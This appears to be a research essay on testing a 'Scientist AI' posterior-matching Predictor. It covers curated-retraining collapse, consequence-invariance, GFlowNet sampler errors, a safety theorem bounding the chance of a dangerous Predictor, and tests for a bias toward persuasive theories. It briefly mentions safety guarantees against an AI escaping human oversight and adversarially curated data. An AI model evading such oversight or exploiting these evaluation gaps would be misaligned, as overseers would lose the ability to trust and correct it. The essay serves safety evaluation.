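Differing tastes can prevent a total collapse. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied two groups with different favorites, with one group picked at random to choose each time. If neither group much likes the other's favorites, and outputs that neither group favors keep becoming rarer, the model settles on a mixture of the two groups' favorites, in proportions close to how often each group chooses. This preserves variety but not accuracy. If people who favor conspiracy theories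 make 70 percent of the choices and people who suspect farmers make the rest, the lake system would end up near 70 percent poisoning and 30 percent algae, and heat, the most probable cause, would disappear.

Another extension, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), reports that a limited amount of real data fails to protect a model from people who choose outputs maliciously. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the work to models that train on one another's outputs, where even well-meant choices can make matters worse. These results all concern systems that imitate what people selected, which Scientist AI is not supposed to do.

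### Recording a choice as a choice

Under the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues allow what users do with a Predictor's answers to enter only a later dataset, and they require developers to contextualize it there. The official's choice would be recorded as a communication act, such as "on 3 May, this official chose the poisoning theory from ten that the system proposed".

Like readers' ratings, such a record changes the posterior only to the extent that the choice is evidence, and an official who always picks poisoning provides no evidence. Retraining doesn't give the choice more weight, because the next posterior starts from the same prior and counts the record once. In curated retraining, by contrast, each round starts from the distribution that the previous round distorted.

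This protection depends on the record showing that the theory came from the AI system and that the official chose it from ten samples. Suppose the official publishes a report that blames poisoning and mentions neither fact. The next dataset would then contain what looks like an independent claim from an informed source. If ten agencies use the same system and publish similar reports, the system could treat its own suggestion as ten independent claims. Developers could log every theory the system releases and search later documents for matches, but a theory is easy to reword. It would help more if users disclosed where a theory came from and how many others they saw.

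Choices also affect what people measure. If the official orders a test that detects poisoning 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a negative result lowers the posterior probability of poisoning from 10 percent to about 1 percent. So if people pick a theory because it is persuasive and then test it, they can correct the mistake, provided somebody reports that the theory failed.

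Reports of failure may be getting scarcer. Bao and colleagues found that authors rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent, doing so in only 0.8 percent of papers, and that every language model they tested did so even less often. Across 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, the share without any statement of a null result rose after the release of ChatGPT. We would expect this rise if researchers were already taking up AI suggestions and publishing the results, though the timing doesn't prove that AI caused it. If so, a future system would learn from a literature that earlier systems had helped to select.

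### Choices that happen out of sight

Developers, users and buyers make many other choices that can favor persuasive theories. Consequence-invariance, the ban on rewarding a Predictor for its effects, covers only some of them:

| Choice | Does consequence-invariance forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Keeping the checkpoint that users liked best | Yes |
| Adding users' favorite theories to the current training run | Yes |
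| Choosing a successor Predictor by how earlier ones did with users | Yes, but outsiders can hardly check |
| Raising the prior of theories that users enjoy | No, but a separate condition requires a neutral prior |
| Setting the list length or standing instructions to please users | No, but the scaffold must follow explicit, audited criteria |
| Rewording a question until a favorite theory appears | No |
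| Funding or buying the system with the most appealing theories | No |

Users can affect which theory they get by how they word the question and whether they ask for another answer. Someone who asks "What killed the fish?" should get poisoning in one sample out of ten, but someone who asks "How could somebody have poisoned the lake?" will get it every time. Both answers are honest, because the second question tells the system to take poisoning as given. Pressing a button for another answer has the same effect as giving the user a longer list to choose from. A user who accepts only poisoning and gives up after five tries will get it 41 percent of the time, and a screenshot of the last answer won't show the ones the user rejected.

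The successor row also covers decisions made outside the training code. Bengio and colleagues want no feedback loop through which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". Read literally, this applies to a company that drops a line of research because users found its theories dull. Companies make such decisions in meetings, for several reasons at once, so an auditor won't find them by reading the training code.

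No rule for developers can control which systems customers keep using. Suppose two companies start with the same number of customers and follow the specification exactly, but an ordinary training error makes one company's Predictor assign poisoning a probability of 20 percent instead of 10. If 90 percent of that company's customers renew each year, compared with 80 percent of the other's, after ten years it will have kept (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, times as many of its original customers. Most of the remaining customers would then be using the Predictor with the error, even though neither company rewarded persuasion.

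Selection among many systems also makes rare faults matter more. The safety theorem's guarantee covers a single Predictor. If one training run in 1,000 produces a certain fault, the chance that at least one of 100 independently trained systems has it is about 10 percent. If the fault makes a system's theories more appealing, buyers are more likely to choose that system than an average one.

Competition favors accuracy, though, when buyers soon learn the right answer. A water company that keeps digging up the wrong pipe on a system's advice will look for a better system, and so will a laboratory whose experiments keep failing. But people are most likely to ask for theories about questions whose answers come late or never, such as what caused a single fish kill, and for those questions competition favors persuasion.

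## Test the trained sampler for errors and for a taste for the persuasive

A developer could pass every check so far and still train a network that gives the poisoning theory a probability of 20 percent instead of 10. Real networks only approximate the posterior, because developers run out of computing power long before the loss reaches zero. The remaining errors might not favor any kind of theory, or they might tend to favor theories that people find convincing.

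### Missed theories and badly weighted ones

In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues compare the space of theories to a landscape in which altitude stands for probability. A network in training is like a walker who can't see and has only an altimeter. It may miss a whole mountain of probable theories, or find one but misjudge how probability varies near the summit.

For theories that the network has found but given the wrong probability, the plan suggests estimating the network's error and putting an interval around each probability. A guardrail can then be cautious by using the upper end of the interval for harm. But neither end is safe for someone reading the theories. If the interval for poisoning runs from 5 to 20 percent, using the upper end favors the persuasive theory, while using the lower end could lead officials to overlook a crime.

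An interval doesn't help with a theory the network has never considered. The plan would address this by giving the system all existing human scientific theories and scoring each one by its prior and likelihood. The system could still fail to consider a good theory, but only one that scientists hadn't already proposed.

This remedy may help attractive theories more than dull ones, because people tend to write down and repeat the theories they like. Suppose that poisoning has a posterior of 10 percent, and that 30 dull theories, each a particular combination of heat, wind and depth, have 3 percent each. People have proposed poisoning and ten of the dull theories, and the network finds five of the other twenty by itself. These 16 theories have a total posterior of 10 + 15 × 3 = 55 percent. Even if the network weights them perfectly relative to one another, it gives poisoning 10/55, or 18 percent.

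Leaving out the human theories could be worse, because the network might then miss heat altogether. A developer could instead extend the list by varying each human theory mechanically, to include combinations nobody has published. To check for the bias, an evaluator could withhold some dull and some striking theories with equal scores, then compare how many of each the trained sampler finds.

### What a low loss can hide

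Developers will probably offer a low training loss as evidence that a sampler is accurate. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, worked out when this is good evidence. (This is Rui Hu, not the Hu of the arithmetic experiments.) For trajectory balance, their bound is

error ≤ c × √(r × average loss)

The error is the sum of the KL divergences between the sampler and its target in both directions. To get c, we add up the gaps between the probability the sampler gives each path and the probability it should give. The remaining term, r, is the largest ratio of a path's share of those gaps to its share of the training samples.

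Take the half-trained sampler that gave heat, algae and poisoning 50, 30 and 20 percent when the posterior was 60, 30 and 10. Its measured loss depends on how often training visits each theory:

| Visits to heat, algae and poisoning | Average loss | Actual error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.10 |
| 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.088 | 0.64 |

The sampler is the same in both rows. Its loss is about an eighth as large in the second only because training hardly ever visits the poisoning theory, where the sampler makes its biggest error. An evaluator should therefore ask the developers which theories they averaged the loss over, and have them calculate it separately for theories that people find appealing.

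Training can also stop improving the sampler while errors remain. Rui Hu and colleagues split the error into a part that small changes to the network's weights could reduce and a remainder that they couldn't. The loss gradient contains no information about the remainder. The remainder is zero for a model that stores a separate number for every step, but it can be nonzero for a real network, which has to reuse its weights across many theories. In *When do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) showed that what a graph-reading network can represent limits which distributions its sampler can match.

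Something equivalent could happen with theories in English. If a network represented "well supported" and "often repeated" in almost the same way, it would have trouble lowering the probability of an often-repeated theory without also lowering that of a well-supported one. Nobody has shown that this happens in a posterior-matching sampler, but if it does, more training might not fix it.

### Which way the errors lean

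Samplers can develop preferences that nobody rewarded. In one experiment in *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), researchers tuned an image generator to produce digits of the right parity (odd or even). With a loss called relative trajectory balance, the generator mostly got the parity right but produced too many 0s when it was supposed to draw even digits. The researchers attribute this to 0 being easier to distinguish from the odd digits than the other even digits are. Such favoritism was worse with losses that concentrate on the highest peaks of the distribution than with losses that spread probability more widely.

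The order in which a network learns things may matter too. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes how a GFlowNet that explores by taking occasional random steps may draw too many samples from a region it already fits well and misrepresent other probable regions. If a developer starts the search with known human theories, the network may fit those first.

A persuasive theory might benefit from both effects, since it is often distinctive and familiar. Limited computing power may also favor it, because the likelihood of "poison kills fish" is easy to work out. But the network could also err in the other direction. Heat kills fish every summer, so the network may learn the heat theory best. The poisoning theory includes a grudge and a cover-up, so it has more statements, which give the network more chances to overrate or underrate it. We can't tell from the argument about incentives which effect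 is larger, so someone has to measure it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that one kind of ordinary error, overconfidence, becomes rare with training, assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. With a margin of 10 percent, the Predictor is overconfident when it gives a statement more than 95 percent although the statement's posterior is below 90, or less than 5 percent although the posterior is above 10. Giving poisoning 20 percent instead of 10 doesn't count as overconfidence, whatever the margin. The assumption implies that this error also shrinks eventually, but not how quickly.

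### The safety bound

The 2026 safety theorem deals with more dangerous errors. It states that, at any point in training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a named harm by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands with similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share of any band. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000.

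The proof takes only a few lines because it averages the shares over the bands. Showing that the two terms are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10^(−20,000). They add that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only an illustration.

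A shared cause changes this figure enormously. Suppose 1 percent of Predictors have a single fault that makes each of the 10,000 errors 99.99 percent likely, and the rest never make these errors. Any particular error still occurs in about 1 percent of Predictors, but about 0.4 percent of Predictors make all 10,000.

### Is a familiarity bias rare enough?

The theorem leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A general bias toward familiar-sounding theories is such a mistake, but the errors it causes all go in the same direction, so it could produce the kind of pattern that Bengio and colleagues expect to be rare.

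Before training, the bias is probably rare, because a network with random weights contains no information about which theories are familiar. In the simplest version of the designers' geometric argument, errors are equally likely in every direction, so any one direction accounts on average for 1/d of the squared error, where d is the number of directions. With a huge d, a network whose errors mostly favored familiar theories would be extremely rare.

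Training could make a harmful familiarity bias common, because a network learns from its data which theories people repeat. If training raised the share of networks with this bias from one in a billion to one in two, C_bad would be at least 500 million, and the bound would allow a 50 percent chance of getting such a network. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward the harm. But a network can learn a familiarity bias without such a signal, because the data repeats familiar theories. Contextualization only helps if the network learns to discount that repetition.

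The designers allow for something like this, noting that their estimate of a harm's rarity weakens if the errors behind it lie in directions that many networks share and that the loss hardly penalizes. Training should reduce a large familiarity bias, because it would raise the loss noticeably, but a small one may remain.

A small bias may also count as harmless under the theorem's definition. If designers specified a large harm, such as half the country's water agencies acting on false poisoning theories, a single bias might be enough to cause it. The argument from coordination therefore gives little protection against this fault, even if it works well against an AI system escaping human oversight.

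Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for counterevidence by training networks from many independent starting points and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The same approach is easier to apply to the familiarity bias, because that fault is easier to measure. If each trained copy's errors were equally likely to lean toward or away from familiar theories, 18 or more of 20 copies would lean toward them only about once in 5,000 tries.

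### Compare the samples with an exact posterior

The most direct test uses a domain small enough for a computer to score every theory. Deleu, Góis and colleagues ran this test in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), using the 29,281 loop-free diagrams in which arrows show which of five variables directly depend on which others. For each of 20 known diagrams, they generated 100 data points, scored every possible diagram by prior times likelihood, and trained a GFlowNet on the same score. The GFlowNet's probabilities for features such as a particular arrow correlated strongly with the exact probabilities.

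This is good evidence that posterior matching works on a small scale, but a strong correlation doesn't rule out errors. A sampler could give every improbable arrow twice its proper probability and still correlate well. The probabilities of individual features can also match when those of whole theories don't. Suppose two rival arrows each have a posterior probability of 50 percent and never appear together. A sampler that included each arrow independently half the time would match both probabilities, but a quarter of its diagrams would contain both arrows. Evaluators should therefore compare the probabilities of whole theories as well.

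Deleu and colleagues also tested the sampler on real measurements of proteins in human immune cells. They scored it by how often it ranked an arrow in an accepted reference diagram above one that wasn't in it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. An exact calculation from an earlier study scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and an older sampling method 0.665. The reference diagram may be incomplete, which affects all three scores, but the gap between 0.816 and 0.700 suggests that approximation made the ranking considerably less accurate.

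More data made training harder. With a large dataset, the posterior concentrates on a few diagrams, and adding one arrow can change the score drastically. The network struggled to fit such large changes. It also seemed to underfit when the researchers moved from 20 variables to 50. So even though more data should bring the posterior closer to the truth, it can make the sampler worse at matching that posterior.

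*A theory of continuous generative flow networks* (2023) extended these comparisons to a sampler that also had to estimate the numerical parameters of each diagram. Its values were significantly more probable under the exact posterior than those of rival methods. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024), Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio built a domain of 72,296 small graphs in which a computer can calculate both the correct and the learned probability of every graph in about ten seconds. They expected errors to grow with the complexity of the scoring rule, and the errors mostly did. But even when every graph had the same score, the errors were only a little smaller, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in learning how the steps fit together. A sampler of theories could similarly make errors that depend on how a theory is built, such as how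 many statements it has.

A sampler that works in a small domain may not work in a large one. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) includes a theoretical analysis in which these samplers have more difficulty generalizing in larger spaces, and the space of theories in English is vastly larger than 72,296 graphs. For larger domains, da Silva and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require scoring everything, and they found it tracked correctness better than the usual evaluations.

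These tests also can't detect a preference for persuasive theories, because nobody finds one abstract graph more persuasive than another. Evaluators could test for that preference by inventing a lake with 12 possible causes of death, each present or absent. That gives 4,096 theories, few enough to score exactly. They would assign a probability to each cause and to the evidence given each combination of causes, then train the sampler twice. For the second run, they would swap the names "a worker poisoned the water" and "wind mixed the water" without changing the assigned probabilities. A correct sampler's probabilities for the two explanations would swap too, so any preference that stayed with the poisoning story would have to come from its words.

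Even this test could miss a bias that appears in ordinary use. A network might do the arithmetic correctly when someone supplies all the probabilities, yet favor familiar theories when it has to estimate the probabilities itself.

### Simulate data from a known theory

Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues described in 2018, can test a sampler without an exact posterior. The evaluator draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from that theory, and gives the data to the sampler. The theory that produced the data is a random draw from the posterior, so the sampler's draws should follow the same distribution. The evaluator repeats this many times and checks for systematic differences between the theories that produced the data and the sampler's draws.

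Suppose the evidence in a set of simulated lakes gives poisoning a 10 percent probability, and the sampler draws one theory for each lake. If the sampler is correct, poisoning is the true cause but the sampled theory names another in 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent, of lakes. The reverse also happens in 9 percent. If the sampler instead draws poisoning 20 percent of the time, the first figure falls to 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent, and the second rises to 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. Testers can detect the error from this imbalance without calculating the posterior.

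With more draws, the evaluator can rank the true theory among them. With nine draws, the true theory can take any of ten ranks, and each should come up equally often. Researchers usually rank by a numerical quantity in the model, but they could rank by how appealing readers find each theory. If the true theory ranked near the least appealing end too often, the sampler would be favoring appealing theories.

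A sampler that ignores the data and always draws from the prior passes this test, because the true theory also came from the prior and so the two match on average. Ranking the draws by likelihood reveals this fault, because the true theory will usually fit the data better than theories drawn from the prior.

The test also assumes that the prior and likelihood are correct, since it uses them to simulate the data. If the target gives poisoning too much probability, too many of the simulated lakes will be poisoned, and the sampler will still look well calibrated. For questions about history or psychology, it may be hard to simulate realistic data at all.

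### Change one thing in the question

Bengio and colleagues propose stress tests with minimal pairs, which are questions that differ in only one respect. An evaluator might ask about a claim once as a fact and once as something a person said, or use the factual form on topics where the training data contains mostly people's claims. The researchers also suggest cross-context tests, which check whether answers about a claim are consistent with answers about the people who made it.

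The required fit between probabilities can be calculated exactly. If the resident blames the worker 40 percent of the time when he is guilty and 20 percent when he isn't, and the probability of poisoning is 10 percent, the probability of an accusation should be 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 22 percent. An accusation should then raise the probability of poisoning to 18 percent. A network that confused "x is true" with "people say x" might give 22 percent for both the poisoning and the accusation, which is inconsistent with the resident's rates of blame.

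But a Predictor with biased probabilities still passes if they are as consistent with each other as the correct ones. For example, if it wrongly starts with a 20 percent probability of poisoning, it should expect to hear the accusation 24 percent of the time and raise that probability to 33 percent after hearing it.

Paraphrases can reveal some of this bias if one wording is much more familiar than the other. "Glyphosate" and "N-(phosphonomethyl)glycine" are names for the same weedkiller, so a theory should get the same probability with either name. If the theory gets a higher probability with the familiar name, the wording is influencing the answer. The test would still miss a bias toward the idea of a poisoner, because changing the wording doesn't change the idea.

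### Regress frequency on appeal

The remaining test measures a taste for persuasion directly. Evaluators hold the evidence fixed, collect many theories that differ in appeal, and fit

ln(sampling frequency) = a + b × ln(posterior) + c × appeal

Appeal here is the share of readers who accept the theory. A sampler that matches the posterior has b = 1 and c = 0. With RLHF, taking logarithms turns the factor exp(approval/β) into an added approval/β. The three lake theories with a penalty strength of β = 0.2 therefore give b = 1 and c = 5:

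| Target | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior | 1 | 0 |
| RLHF starting from the posterior, β = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF starting from the posterior, β = 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| The posterior cubed | 3 | 0 |
| The square root of the posterior | 0.5 | 0 |

Reporting both coefficients separates two faults that look alike in a few samples. A value of b below 1 means the sampler produces all improbable theories too often, including dull ones. A positive c means it favors the appealing ones in particular. The size of c also matters, because at c = 0.2 poisoning rises only from 10 to 11 percent, which few users would notice.

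Three theories aren't enough, because three numbers (a, b and c) can fit any three frequencies perfectly. Evaluators would need dozens of theories, including probable ones that readers dislike and improbable ones that they like. Otherwise appeal and posterior rise together, and the regression can't separate their effects. The invented lake with swapped names helps because it changes a theory's appeal without changing its posterior.

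The test also needs many samples. In 1,000 samples, a theory with a 10 percent probability appears about 100 times, give or take 10. That is enough to distinguish 10 percent from 20 percent, but distinguishing it from 11 percent takes roughly 10,000 samples.

Evaluators could also vary the stated audience, writing in one version of the question that the answer is for a tabloid reporter and in another that it is for a toxicologist. They should add to both versions that the reader was chosen by lottery, because a reporter's interest might otherwise be evidence of a crime. The reader's identity then has no bearing on what killed the fish, so the sampler should give each theory with the same frequency in both versions.

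Several things could make a biased sampler look clean:

- The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an evaluator may drop theories that never appear. Those include the theories that the sampler has missed. (Even a perfect sampler has a 37 percent chance of not producing a theory with a 0.1 percent posterior in 1,000 draws, so it's better to read the probabilities from the network where possible.)
- Outside small domains, evaluators have to estimate the posterior. If they use a language model that likes the same stories as the sampler, the two biases cancel and c comes out near zero.
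- Readers' acceptance may not capture the right kind of appeal. Bao and colleagues found that scientists favored hypotheses resembling their own, so a test for specialists should also measure familiarity.
- An average can hide opposite biases, for example if the sampler favors striking theories about crime and avoids them in medicine.

Noise can also make an unbiased sampler look biased. If the estimated posteriors are inaccurate and appeal is correlated with the true posteriors, the regression attributes some of the posterior's effect to appeal. Evaluators should therefore run the same test on a copy of the network trained with the RLHF target. If β is 0.2 and c isn't near 5 for that copy, the test isn't working.

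None of the sampler experiments described here estimated c. They used graphs, digits and geometric shapes, and the researchers measured accuracy, not whether errors favored what people find convincing. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in the 2026 paper and leave tests of their assumptions to future work. A small language model trained on the invented lake would be enough for a first estimate, without a full Scientist AI.
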